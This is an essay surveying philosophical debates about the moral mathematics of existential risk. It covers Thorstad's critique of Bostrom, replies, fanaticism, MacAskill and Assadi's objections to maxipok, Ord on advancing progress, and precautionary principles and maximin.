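In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), David Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, accepts total utilitarianism for the sake of argument but objects to the arithmetic. He thinks Bostrom and others confuse cumulative risk with risk per period, ignore background risk, and overestimate the future population.

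Cumulative risk is the chance of a catastrophe over a long stretch of time, and period risk is the chance of one during part of that stretch, such as a century. To have even a 10<sup>−8</sup> chance of surviving for a billion years, or 10 million centuries, humanity would need to reduce period risk to about two in a million per century. Many people in the field put this century's risk at 15 to 20%, roughly 100,000 times higher. In his calculation, Bostrom counts a small cut in risk as a small chance of securing all 10<sup>16</sup> lives. But people today mostly affect the risk in their own century, and a later catastrophe could still prevent many of those lives.

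A model in another of Thorstad's papers, *High risk, low reward*, shows how much this matters. Suppose that every century humanity survives has the same value, v, and that every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity has a probability of 1 − r of surviving the first century, (1 − r)<sup>2</sup> of surviving the first two, and so on. The expected value of the future is then

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)<sup>2</sup> + v(1 − r)<sup>3</sup> + … = v(1 − r)/r.

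If the risk is 20% per century, the terms are 0.8v, 0.64v, 0.512v and so on, which add up to 4v. Suppose somebody removes all of this century's risk but cannot change the risk in later centuries. Humanity will certainly survive this century, which is worth v, and will then have the same prospects as before, worth 4v. The total is 5v, so removing the risk adds only v.

The gain from removing this century's risk is the same for any constant level of risk. At 0.1% per century, the future is worth 999v, and removing this century's risk raises it to 1,000v. Halving this century's risk also adds the same amount whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. But cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds 0.05v if the risk is 20% per century and 0.5v if it is 2%. In this model, a higher level of risk therefore weakens the case for reducing it, although people who warn that existential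 risk is very high usually mean to strengthen that case.

In Bostrom's conservative scenario, each century contains about a billion lives, so under these assumptions a future worth 5v is worth 5 billion lives. Lowering this century's risk by one millionth of one percentage point then saves 5 billion × 10<sup>−8</sup> = 50 lives in expectation, instead of the 100 million Bostrom calculated.

Thorstad made the same correction to larger estimates of the future, including some by Hilary Greaves and MacAskill:

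| Scenario | Future lives, ignoring risk | Expected lives at 20% risk per century | Expected lives at 0.1% risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity stays on Earth (Bostrom) | 10<sup>16</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Humanity settles the solar system | 10<sup>27</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Humanity settles the Milky Way | 10<sup>36</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>28</sup> |

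The settlement figures are still enormous because Thorstad generously spreads the population evenly over time, as if people had already filled the galaxy. But at a 20% risk per century, humanity would have only about a two-in-ten-billion chance of surviving another 10,000 years.

Progress might make later centuries better than this one. Thorstad considers a 10% relative cut in this century's risk, from 20% to 18%. This cut is worth 0.1v if every century is equally valuable, 0.5v if value grows in proportion to time, and 4.5v if it grows with the square of time. If value grew exponentially by 25% per century, or only about 0.2% per year, the future would have infinite expected value even at a 20% risk per century. Thorstad replies that such growth cannot continue forever. If average income grew at 2.1% per year for 110 centuries, it would exceed 10<sup>100</sup> dollars. His reply is reasonable,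 but a long period of growth that eventually stopped could still make the future much more valuable than it is in his other models.

Background risk also affects the choice between actual programmes. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1% of its current level. Their most favourable figures gave a cost of 12.5 cents per year of life saved. Thorstad added a total existential risk of 20% per century from all causes, which raised the cost to $50. When he also assumed that the money would reduce biological risk only in this century, the cost rose to $250. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, by his estimate, so the two corrections together made them a better use of money than reducing biological risk.

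On population, Thorstad objects that the number of people a planet could support is a poor guide to how many will live there. Global fertility has fallen from over five children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3. He cites a projection by the demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman and no more than 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. With 30 billion future lives, Bostrom's reduction of 10<sup>−8</sup> would save 300 lives even with no background risk. The projection is weaker evidence than the arithmetic about risk, because nobody can know what fertility will be in a thousand years, and a small population could grow again.

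### The time of perils

Thorstad's models weaken the expected-value argument most if the risk stays high forever, but many people who think existential risk is high expect it to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils", when they are powerful enough to destroy themselves but have not yet learned to control that power. On the time-of-perils hypothesis, humanity faces high risk for a few centuries and, if it survives, very low risk afterwards.

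This greatly changes the value of reducing risk now. Suppose again that somebody cuts this century's risk from 20% to 18%. If the risk remains at 20% for two centuries and then falls to 0.01% per century, *High risk, low reward* puts the value of the cut at 160v, which is 1,600 times its value if the risk never falls. If the dangerous period lasts for ten centuries, the cut is worth about 27v, and if it lasts for fifty, only 0.1v.

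Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend but can expect a long and happy life if they survive it. That person should do a great deal to improve their odds. Someone who faces the same daily risk for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time they have. The hypothesis therefore supports maxipok only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low.

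Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown this. People who call the present dangerous usually blame new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. Sagan and Toby Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad thinks they do not explain how it would become wise enough. For example, greater unity might lead governments to care about everyone's safety instead of only their own citizens'. But a government that already represents 5% of the world's population could expand its constituency at most twentyfold, and China and India each contain more than 15%. Thorstad doubts that this would reduce the risk nearly enough.

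Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the existential risk from all natural causes at only one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six for total existential risk. A pathogen designed to kill everyone on Earth might also reach a colony on Mars. Distant star systems would be safer, since even a signal takes years to travel between them, but settling many of them would take thousands of years. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the hypothesis but is not convinced.

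Thorstad's most important omission is AI. Some writers think advanced AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single system able to manage every other risk. Thorstad mentions this argument in a footnote but sets it aside as too complicated for the paper. For anyone who expects AI to transform the world this century, it may be the main reason to believe the dangerous period will be short.

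### Replies to Thorstad

In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that nobody should be nearly certain that existential risk will remain high, because there is a reasonable chance that advanced AI will almost eliminate the risk of extinction for billions of years. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such safety is possible and, if so, a 10% chance that humanity will reach it after avoiding one particular catastrophe. Thorstad's objections then reduce the value of avoiding that catastrophe by a factor of about 100 (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), which makes little difference if the original value was astronomical.

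Applying this reply to Bostrom's conservative calculation gives 10<sup>16</sup> × 0.01 × 10<sup>−8</sup> = one million lives. That is a hundredth of Bostrom's answer, but 20,000 times the 50 lives that the calculation gives at a constant 20% risk. Bentham's Bulldog similarly argues that if the chance that people will try to fill the universe with happy lives is 1%, the expected number of lives falls by a factor of only 100.

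A second reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, explains why a constant risk is a strange assumption. Some dangers are ongoing, such as nuclear war, which remains possible as long as the weapons exist. Others may come only once. Superintelligent AI, if it is possible, may kill everyone when it first appears, but the danger may be over if humanity survives the transition. The post suggests a 5 to 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, a figure its author admits is subjective.

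Uncertainty about the level of risk matters even if the risk never changes. At the Stern Review's 0.1% per year, humanity would have less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the true figure is at most a tenth of that, and at 0.01% per year the chance would be about 37%. Someone who finds the two estimates equally plausible should put the chance at about 18%, nearly all of it from the possibility that Ng is right. Averaging the two annual rates and treating the result as certain would be a mistake. The forum comment *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* makes a related criticism of another time-of-perils model. That model assumes an annual risk of one in 10,000 even after the dangerous period ends, which gives humanity a 10<sup>−43</sup> chance of surviving a further million years.

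These replies are right that someone who maximises expected value has to average over all the futures they think possible, and that the largest and safest futures dominate the average. The replies are weaker on the probabilities, because the 10% figures are only illustrative. If the chance of reaching lasting safety were one in a billion, the conservative sum would come to a tenth of a life.

One reader of Bentham's Bulldog's post also pointed out that the argument has become less attractive. Maxipok originally seemed to follow from the size of the future and the danger of some technologies. Now it also depends on a technology that would remove nearly every danger, and on people then choosing to create enormous populations. Bentham's Bulldog adds that the future might contain infinitely many happy minds, but this does not help anyone choose between policies. As another reader replied, if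 that possibility gives one act infinite expected value, it does the same for every other act that leaves it open.

### Tiny chances of enormous value

The more the case for maxipok depends on improbable futures, the more it matters whether people should accept very long odds for a large enough prize. Bostrom himself noted that extremely small chances raise unresolved problems for his kind of theory. Harris, in *Summary: In defence of fanaticism*, describes a donor with £1,500 who can either buy mosquito nets that will probably save a life or support a project to simulate brains on computers, which might allow valuable life to continue indefinitely. The project is probably physically impossible, but its prize is so large that it has the higher expected value.

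Many people think the donor should buy the nets. Philosophers call the contrary view fanaticism. It holds that for any guaranteed benefit, and any probability above zero, there is some larger benefit that would be better even at that probability. Anyone who simply maximises expected value and sets no limit on how good an outcome can be is a fanatic in this sense.

The main defence is that every way of avoiding fanaticism leads to trouble. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of uncertain prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. Most people would consider a 99% chance of a prize better than the certainty of a prize one-tenth the size. But someone who makes this trade 2,000 times, each time multiplying the prize by ten and the probability by 0.99, ends up with about a two-in-a-billion chance of winning anything.

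On a reckless theory, every trade is worth making and this final gamble is better than the certain benefit. On a timid theory, some trade is not worth making, so it can be right to give up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. On a non-transitive theory, every trade is worth making but the final gamble is not better than the certain benefit, so A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. A rule that ignores all probabilities below some threshold, say 10<sup>−30</sup>, is timid, because no prize could make up for a tiny drop in probability that crossed the threshold.

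*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) adds that people who reject fanaticism may have to let distant events they cannot affect decide what they should do. For example, if extra lives add less and less value as the total approaches some limit, a donor choosing between two charities might need to know how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt, although neither charity can affect them. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson later defended a version of this argument against recent objections but still called fanaticism's implications troubling. According to *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney prefers a middle position on which neither the long shot nor the safe option has to be better. That view would allow a donor to follow maxipok in these cases but not require it.

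These arguments show that rejecting fanaticism has unwelcome consequences, but a reader may still find them easier to accept than the conclusion that the donor must fund a project that is almost certainly impossible. Maxipok also does not always require fanaticism. Supporting a treaty that lowered existential risk from 10% to 9% would not be fanatical. A single donor may change the risk by only one millionth of one percentage point, but a million such donors could together lower it by a full percentage point. The charge of fanaticism is much stronger against Bostrom's calculation using a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, and against Bentham's Bulldog's appeal to futures that might have a one-in-a-trillion chance of being possible.

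### If creating new lives has no value

Some people reject the premise that future lives count as much as present ones. On one such view, called neutrality, adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. The 10<sup>16</sup> future lives then add nothing to the case for preventing extinction, whatever the probabilities. Thorstad lists neutrality among the few objections that may succeed even when the number of future lives is astronomical.

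Giving future lives less weight defeats the argument only if that weight is close to zero. If each counted for a thousandth of a present life, Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> lives would be worth 10<sup>13</sup> present lives, and reducing existential risk by 10<sup>−8</sup> would still be worth 100,000, before any of Thorstad's corrections. Many people would find it hard to be completely confident that new lives count for almost nothing. The objection is also weaker for some existential catastrophes other than extinction, since a permanent dictatorship could ruin the lives of people who do exist.

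Bostrom also considered what a utilitarian who takes the person-affecting view should do. Extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, or 240 billion years in total. He put this loss in the same broad range as the harm from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction is very important to such a utilitarian, but not overwhelmingly so.

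Bostrom added that some people now alive might live long enough to benefit from space settlement, perhaps through treatments that halt ageing, and he thought it overconfident to put the chance below about 1%. If such people could gain billions of years of excellent life, existential safety would matter enormously to them, but so would fast medical and technological progress, since they would have to survive until the benefits arrived. When speed and safety conflict, he thinks a total utilitarian should always choose safety. A person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the chance that people will die of old age waiting against the chance that a catastrophe will kill everyone.

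## Improvements that a survival-first rule leaves out

Thorstad disputes how much humanity gains by surviving. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi object to maxipok for a different reason. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), they grant that the long-term future matters most but argue that people can also improve the futures in which humanity survives.

### A world government that prevents extinction

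Suppose advanced bioweapons allow small terrorist groups to kill everyone on Earth, and there is a 1% chance of this happening in the coming century. A strong world government would cut the risk to zero. It would also make authoritarian control permanent and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. Maxipok favours the world government, because only the 1% risk matters under the rule.

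MacAskill and Assadi show what the rule misses by splitting an act's value into two parts. Let x be the act, and let b be a baseline in which the person simply wastes the time or money. P<sub>x</sub> is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if the person does x, and K<sub>x</sub> is the expected value of the future if they do x and no such catastrophe happens. P<sub>b</sub> and K<sub>b</sub> are the same quantities for the baseline. If a future after an existential catastrophe has a value of zero, the act improves on the baseline by

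P<sub>x</sub>K<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>K<sub>b</sub> = (P<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>)K<sub>b</sub> + P<sub>x</sub>(K<sub>x</sub> − K<sub>b</sub>).

The first term on the right is the act's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if humanity avoids catastrophe.

In the world government example, the status quo is the baseline, with P<sub>b</sub> at 0.99 and K<sub>b</sub> set at 1. Under the world government, P<sub>x</sub> is 1 and K<sub>x</sub> is 0.95. Its existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01, and its trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The world government therefore makes the future worse by 0.04 overall, but someone following maxipok would still choose it because it raises P.

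The conclusion depends on the invented figures and on the loss being permanent. If the risk of extinction were 10% instead of 1%, the world government would be worth having, since it would gain 0.10 and lose 0.05. If the regime collapsed after a tenth of the future's value had passed, the trajectory impact would shrink to −0.005, and the world government would again be worth having. Thorstad's point about later risks doesn't change the conclusion, because those risks reduce the value of surviving and the loss from permanent oppression by the same proportion.

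### Why maxipok needs an all-or-nothing future

Maxipok would still be good advice if cases like this never arose. They would be ruled out by an assumption that MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy. Dichotomy is the claim that nearly all possible futures fall into two groups, one with little or no value and one with very high value, and that nothing people do can move the future out of those groups.

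Suppose all surviving futures are within a thousandth of one another in value. The best possible constitution would then add at most 0.001 to the value of a surviving future, while a treaty that lowered existential risk by one percentage point would add about 0.01. Trajectory impact would hardly matter in any important decision, so someone who considered only existential impact would rarely go wrong. If surviving futures instead ranged evenly from terrible to wonderful, the constitution might matter more than the treaty.

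Bostrom acknowledged something like this in 2013, in a reply to the philosopher Nick Beckstead. He wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if they vary continuously. There are three serious arguments for such a sharp division, though it looks doubtful at first because a permanent dictator could presumably make the world anything from hellish to excellent.

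### Convergence on good values

In the same reply, Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best possible path over time. On this view, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve perhaps 90%. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape.

They reply with the example of an immortal dictator who controls the whole world. The dictator might learn what is morally best and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Without a dictator, people could still make moral mistakes or find that earlier decisions had limited their choices. Competition between societies might push them all in one direction, but future people would probably understand the process well enough to stop it.

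Growing wealth provides a better argument for convergence. People benefit less and less from extra spending on themselves, but someone who wants to do good may value the second million lives saved as much as the first. Suppose a person's satisfaction is ln(x) + 0.001y, where x is their spending on themselves and y is their spending on moral causes. They will keep the first 1,000 units of wealth and give away the rest. If they have a million units, 99.9% will go to moral causes, even though their moral motive is weak. If future people are immensely rich, they might devote nearly all the resources of the cosmos to whatever they think is good.

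Some selfish desires have no natural limit, such as the wish to live as long as possible or to collect star systems. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, they can use up any amount of wealth competing. Spending on moral goals may also do no good. MacAskill and Assadi imagine people using the cosmos to build endless temples to a favoured god.

A defender of convergence might answer that people who want to do whatever is right, but are unsure what that is, should agree more as they share evidence and arguments. This is plausible for people with open minds. But someone who only wants to help chickens and someone who only wants to help cows could agree on every fact and still want different things. Even complete agreement among people who want to do whatever is right would support Dichotomy only if most people with power had that motive.

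### A ceiling on value

The second argument is that a nearly ideal future may be easy to reach because there is a limit to how good any future can be. For example, the value of an outcome might be f(S), where S is its total wellbeing and f is a function such as tanh that always increases but never exceeds 1. Since tanh(3) is about 0.995, a future with 300 units of wellbeing would be only about half a per cent better than one with three.

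This view has some common-sense support. MacAskill and Assadi describe a world of a hundred billion people who are free, peaceful and very happy, on an Earth restored to a natural paradise. Hardly anyone would give up that world for a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of an even better one.

The argument works only if the ceiling is low enough that most surviving civilisations get close to it, but high enough that humanity is not close already. If humanity were already close, little would be lost by dying out now. A ceiling also makes the value of an act depend on how much wellbeing exists elsewhere, the difficulty Wilkinson raised with his example of ancient Egypt. If the universe already contains vast alien populations, humanity can change the total only slightly. The curve is almost a straight line over such a small range, so someone who believes in the ceiling should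 choose much as if there were none.

MacAskill and Assadi's strongest reply concerns bad futures. In their example, future beings fill the solar system with excruciating suffering, and a machine could either end it painlessly or increase it tenfold. It seems reasonable to use the machine only if the chance of increasing the suffering is below 10%, which implies that ten times the suffering is ten times as bad. (The paper attaches the 10% to the painless ending, apparently by mistake.) If there is no limit to how bad a future can be, the values of bad futures do not cluster near zero, and making one of those futures less bad could be the most valuable thing anyone does.

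It could also follow that human survival is bad in expectation. About 10<sup>22</sup> star systems are within reach. If a single happy solar system already has close to the maximum possible value, while suffering keeps adding up across systems, even a one-in-10<sup>22</sup> chance of the worst case would outweigh the best. Anyone who accepted that would have a reason to promote extinction, the opposite of what maxipok recommends.

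One could object that beings whose lives were worse than death would choose to die, but someone else might keep them alive. A reader might also take such an extreme conclusion as evidence against limiting how good the world can be without limiting how bad it can be. But limiting badness too means accepting that, past some point, more torture hardly makes the world worse.

### Uses of resources that dwarf the rest

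The third argument, which doesn't depend on convergence or a ceiling, is that the best use of matter and energy may be thousands of times better than nearly anything else people are likely to do with them. MacAskill and Assadi call this hypothetical best product "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be whatever kind of computer produces the most pleasure per joule. A civilisation that made anything else would achieve almost none of the enormous value it could have achieved with valorium.

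The comparison has to be with the uses of matter that future people are likely to choose, which are a tiny and unrepresentative set of the possible arrangements. Almost every possible arrangement is worthless, but that does not show that the likely ones are. Carmakers, for example, produce working cars even though almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car.

Evidence from human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one preliminary survey, over half the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the perceived strength of light, sound and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there are signs that pleasure does too. Both patterns could hold. Holding newborn twins may be less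 than twice as good as holding one baby, while holding a baby is many times better than eating ice cream.

MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten years of neutral existence. Three days is about a thousandth of ten years, so someone who prefers the long option does not think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have known. The choice involves no gamble, so a dislike of risk cannot explain the answer. But nobody knows what the best possible experience would be like, and humans did not evolve to be happy. They evolved to feel terrible pain more easily than rapture, presumably because an animal can lose everything within minutes but can't gain nearly as much in that time. MacAskill and Assadi end up agnostic about this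 third argument.

### Divided resources

Even if valorium exists, several groups with different values may share the universe. If the groups that make valorium control 30% of the star systems and everyone else produces almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 30% of the best possible. Their share could be any percentage, so the value of the future could fall anywhere between almost nothing and the best possible.

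If the best possible future is worth 1 and humanity will almost certainly survive, the formula implies that raising the share of the groups that make valorium from 30% to 31% adds about 0.01. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point adds only 0.003, because the future it saves is worth 0.30. As the value of a typical surviving future falls further below the best, the potential gain from improving it grows and the gain from surviving shrinks.

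One reply is that dividing space among a great many groups would make futures more alike. The good and bad outcomes across millions of independent territories would average out to a predictable total, so the main task would be to survive until the division. But people could still change a predictable average. A law written before settlement that made every territory slightly more likely to turn out well would raise the average by that amount.

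Uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy. Someone who thinks surviving futures are equally likely to all be near 1 or to be spread evenly from 0 to 1 should expect a good deal of probability in the middle. This would not hold if the best futures were far more valuable on the theories that support Dichotomy, because those theories would then dominate the average. MacAskill and Assadi answer that this reasoning has no stopping point. If a theory on which valorium is 1,000 times better than other goods should outweigh a more plausible theory on which it is ten times better, then a theory on which it is 100,000 times better should outweigh both, which is the same problem of fanaticism that arises with charities.

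### Whether anything but catastrophe lasts

Another defence of maxipok does not rely on Dichotomy. The effects of empires, world wars and changes of religion may all fade over millions of years, so the only lasting difference people today can make may be to the chance of catastrophe. If so, the world government's 5% loss would no longer count in the calculation.

MacAskill and Assadi point out that this defence proves more than it should, since a dictatorship would fade too. It supports maximising the chance that civilisation survives in some form, a narrower goal than maxipok. It would even remove the usual reason for trying to make AI safe, because machines that killed everyone might carry on a civilisation of human origin.

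They also think lock-in is at least as likely as extinction this century. Their first mechanism is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can. A government could instruct such a system to enforce a constitution. Human officials die and change their minds, but the system could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places, and check its current goals against the originals. The second mechanism is space settlement. If the distances between stars make a settled star system easy to defend, whoever arrives first might keep it forever. A dictator could reach either stage gradually by using ten years in power to secure another twenty and developing AGI during that time.

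The mechanisms for lock-in are possible, but any estimate of its probability is a judgement based on little evidence. An AI that kept its instructions word for word might still learn things that changed how it interpreted them. No human institution has ever become permanent, so there are no past cases from which to estimate how often it happens. But humanity has never gone extinct either, so anyone who takes estimates of extinction seriously cannot dismiss lock-in merely because it would be new.

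### Defending maxipok as a rule of thumb

Readers who discussed the paper online objected that many lock-ins already count as existential catastrophes. A lasting tyranny or a takeover by indifferent machines would qualify under Bostrom's definition. On a weaker version of Dichotomy, most lock-ins that make the future predictably worse leave it with less than a tenth of its possible value. If so, the world government's loss of exactly 5% is an unusual case, and maxipok seldom leaves out anything important. A universe split evenly between good and useless civilisations would still be an exception.

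They also objected that the paper makes the rule stricter than Bostrom did. MacAskill and Assadi restate it as the claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any act close to the best overall must be nearly as close to the best at reducing existential risk. For instance, an act that achieves 90% of the greatest possible impact might have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible reduction in existential risk. One clear exception would refute that claim, but a rule of thumb can have many exceptions and still be worth following if people do better with it than they would with another rule.

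MacAskill and Assadi propose working instead on "grand challenges", which they define as events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. They suggest, for example, that treaties on space or the rights of digital minds should expire unless governments renew them, and that no single country or company should control AGI. The proposals are sensible, but it is hard to see how anyone could tell whether a renewal clause changes the value of the whole future by 0.1% or by a millionth of that. Rival governments are also more likely to agree on not destroying the world than on which values should shape it.

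Reducing existential risk is not straightforward either. A reader of *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's own summary of the paper, commented that nobody knows whether slowing AI development or pressing ahead would make AI safer. So there is a strong case against making survival the only goal, but a much weaker one that people can reliably pursue the other goals.

Neither side gives much weight to the ordinary benefits of technology. A malaria drug that arrives ten years early saves many lives, but its trajectory impact is tiny because later generations would have had it anyway. MacAskill and Assadi even list postponing AGI among the ways to improve the future, since people would have more time to decide what to make permanent.

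### Existential hope

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) made an earlier attempt, from within the field, to account for improvements. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, they define an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value. They choose this definition because potential can be partly lost. If a totalitarian regime takes over the world but leaves a slight chance of escape, it is unclear on Bostrom's definition whether a catastrophe has happened.

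Suppose a free future is worth 100, permanent tyranny is worth nothing, and people under a tyrannical regime have a 5% chance of escape. When the regime takes power, expected value falls from 100 to 5. If the chance of escape later disappears, expected value falls from 5 to 0, which is a second existential catastrophe. But if people overthrow the regime, expected value rises from 5 to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such a large gain an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale, and they call the chance of one existential hope. Their historical example is the origin of life, which may have greatly increased the expected value of the Earth's future.

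Greaves calls eucatastrophe the natural inverse of existential catastrophe and asks how useful the concept is in practice. That depends on how bad things are to begin with. If someone puts total existential risk at 20% and thinks all surviving futures are about equally good, removing the risk completely would raise expected value by only a quarter, from 0.8 to 1, so they have no eucatastrophe to hope for. Someone who thinks most surviving futures will fall far short of the best, a possibility that MacAskill and Assadi leave open, has much more to hope for.

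### Bringing all progress forward by a year

Most advocates of progress hope for faster advances in science, medicine and wealth, not one transforming event, and they expect the gains to last. Toby Ord examines that expectation in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He imagines a burst of progress that leaves everything, including technology, institutions and moral attitudes, one year ahead of where it would have been.

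Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* treats the value of humanity's future as the area under a curve of value over time. If the curve is rising, a burst of progress that shifts it a year earlier makes almost every later year better. But humanity's future must end at some point, and the value of the burst depends on whether it also changes when that happens.

For a small example, suppose that humanity has five years left and that the quality of life rises by one unit each year.

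| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No burst of progress | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| Burst, and the end date stays the same | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 20 |
| Burst, and the end comes a year sooner | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | – | 14 |

If the end date is fixed, as with an asteroid or the death of the sun, people skip a year at today's quality and get an extra year at the highest quality, for a gain of five. If progress leads to the end, for example through a weapon that destroys humanity soon after its invention, people skip the first year and get nothing in exchange. Ord compares the second case to skipping an early track on an album that keeps improving, since the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer.

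Ord argues that historians can show that progress has made life better without showing that faster progress would add anything in the long run. He does not claim that faster progress is bad, and he leaves open which kind of end is more likely. Economists often miss the long-run problem because their models let progress continue forever, so each year can gain the next year's improvements early, and no final year is lost. Others discount future wellbeing simply because it comes later, which can justify hurrying, but only by treating the people who live at the end as less important.

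The example also shows that someone unsure whether progress will cause the end can still have reason to prefer one speed over another. Faster progress could gain five units or lose one, so its expected value is positive unless the chance of a progress-driven end is above five in six. The better the last years are compared with today, the higher that threshold. This assumes that the burst brings the dangers sooner without making them worse. If weapons advanced a year and safety measures did not, humanity could lose far more than one year at today's quality.

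Progress might lengthen the future by protecting people from natural disasters sooner, but Ord doubts that this would help much, since natural disasters are the smaller part of the risk. He is more open to differential progress, which means advancing some fields relative to others. But if advancing everything would be harmful and advancing some parts would be good, advancing the remaining parts must be worse than advancing everything. Ord suggests that moral and institutional progress may be among the good parts, and that it might even be right to delay some science and technology. This is not an argument for stopping progress altogether, because a civilisation that keeps improving until it destroys itself may still be better than one that never improves.

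## Precautionary principles and maximin

In Ord's five-year example, the case for hurrying depended on whether the chance of progress bringing about humanity's end was below five in six. Regulators often have to decide about a new technology when nobody can estimate such a probability. Precautionary principles are rules for these cases. Governments wrote them into environmental agreements such as the 1992 Rio Declaration, and campaigners have since cited them in arguing for restrictions on nanotechnology, genetic engineering and AI.

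### The parts of a precautionary principle

The philosopher Neil Manson compared the many versions of the precautionary principle in 2002 and found that they share three parts. The harm condition describes the kind of damage that triggers the rule. The knowledge condition sets how much evidence of danger is required. The remedy is what the authorities must then do. Changing any of the three makes the principle weaker or stronger.

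| Part | Example of a weak version | Example of a strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Harm condition | Serious or irreversible damage | Any harm to health or the environment |
| Knowledge condition | Some scientific evidence, short of proof | Nobody can rule the harm out |
| Remedy | Do not use uncertainty as an excuse to put off cost-effective measures | Ban the activity until its promoters prove it safe |

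The philosopher Lara Buchak explains in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019) that under the weak version of the precautionary principle, lack of certainty is no reason against taking precautions, while under the strong version it is a reason to take them. Suppose some laboratory evidence suggests that a new pesticide kills bees. Under the weak version, a government cannot use the lack of proof to excuse inaction, but it may still decide that the extra harvest is worth more than the bees. Under the strong version, it would have to ban the pesticide even without the laboratory evidence, unless the manufacturer could prove that the pesticide was safe for bees.

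People who compare costs and benefits can accept the weak version, since a 60% chance that the bees will die is a reason to act even without certainty. Only the strong version competes with expected value. An existential-risk researcher might want to combine a strict harm condition (only a threat to humanity's survival counts) with a lax knowledge condition (a mere possibility is enough). As Buchak mentions, such thresholds have the awkward result that a disaster just short of the harm condition requires no action, while a slightly worse one requires drastic measures.

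### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, is one way to make a strong precautionary principle exact. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) takes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A leads to either $100 or a bullet, and option B leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Under maximin, B is the right choice because its worst outcome, the slap, is better than A's, the bullet.

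This seems right only when the odds are unknown. If option A had a one-in-ten-million chance of the bullet and otherwise paid $100, many people would take it, since they take comparable risks on an ordinary car journey.

Gardiner recommends maximin only under certain conditions, three of which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls: the choosers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the options they reject have outcomes they could hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. Rawls himself called maximin a rule of thumb for special circumstances and thought the case for it was strongest when his three conditions hold most fully.

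For technological progress, the condition about gains matters most. Suppose a new coating makes phone screens slightly brighter but might, with unknown probability, poison the world's oceans. Nobody would lose much by doing without it, so maximin is reasonable. A therapy that might cure most cancers is different, because sick people care a great deal about the gain. A civilisation close to the ceiling on value that MacAskill and Assadi discuss would meet the condition more easily, since it would have little left to gain from new inventions, but few people would say that of the world today.

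Buchak sees a dilemma in deciding when people may use maximin. If they may use it only when the outcomes short of disaster are about equally good, it will seldom apply to real policies, but if they use it more widely, they will ignore differences that matter.

### Acting without probabilities

Gardiner's condition about probabilities describes deep uncertainty, which economists also call Knightian uncertainty. Frank Knight distinguished it in 1921 from risk, where people can measure the odds. John Maynard Keynes gave as examples the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years. Jon Elster's example was whether Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000. A political scientist could name a probability if pressed, but Elster doubted that anyone would consider acting on it.

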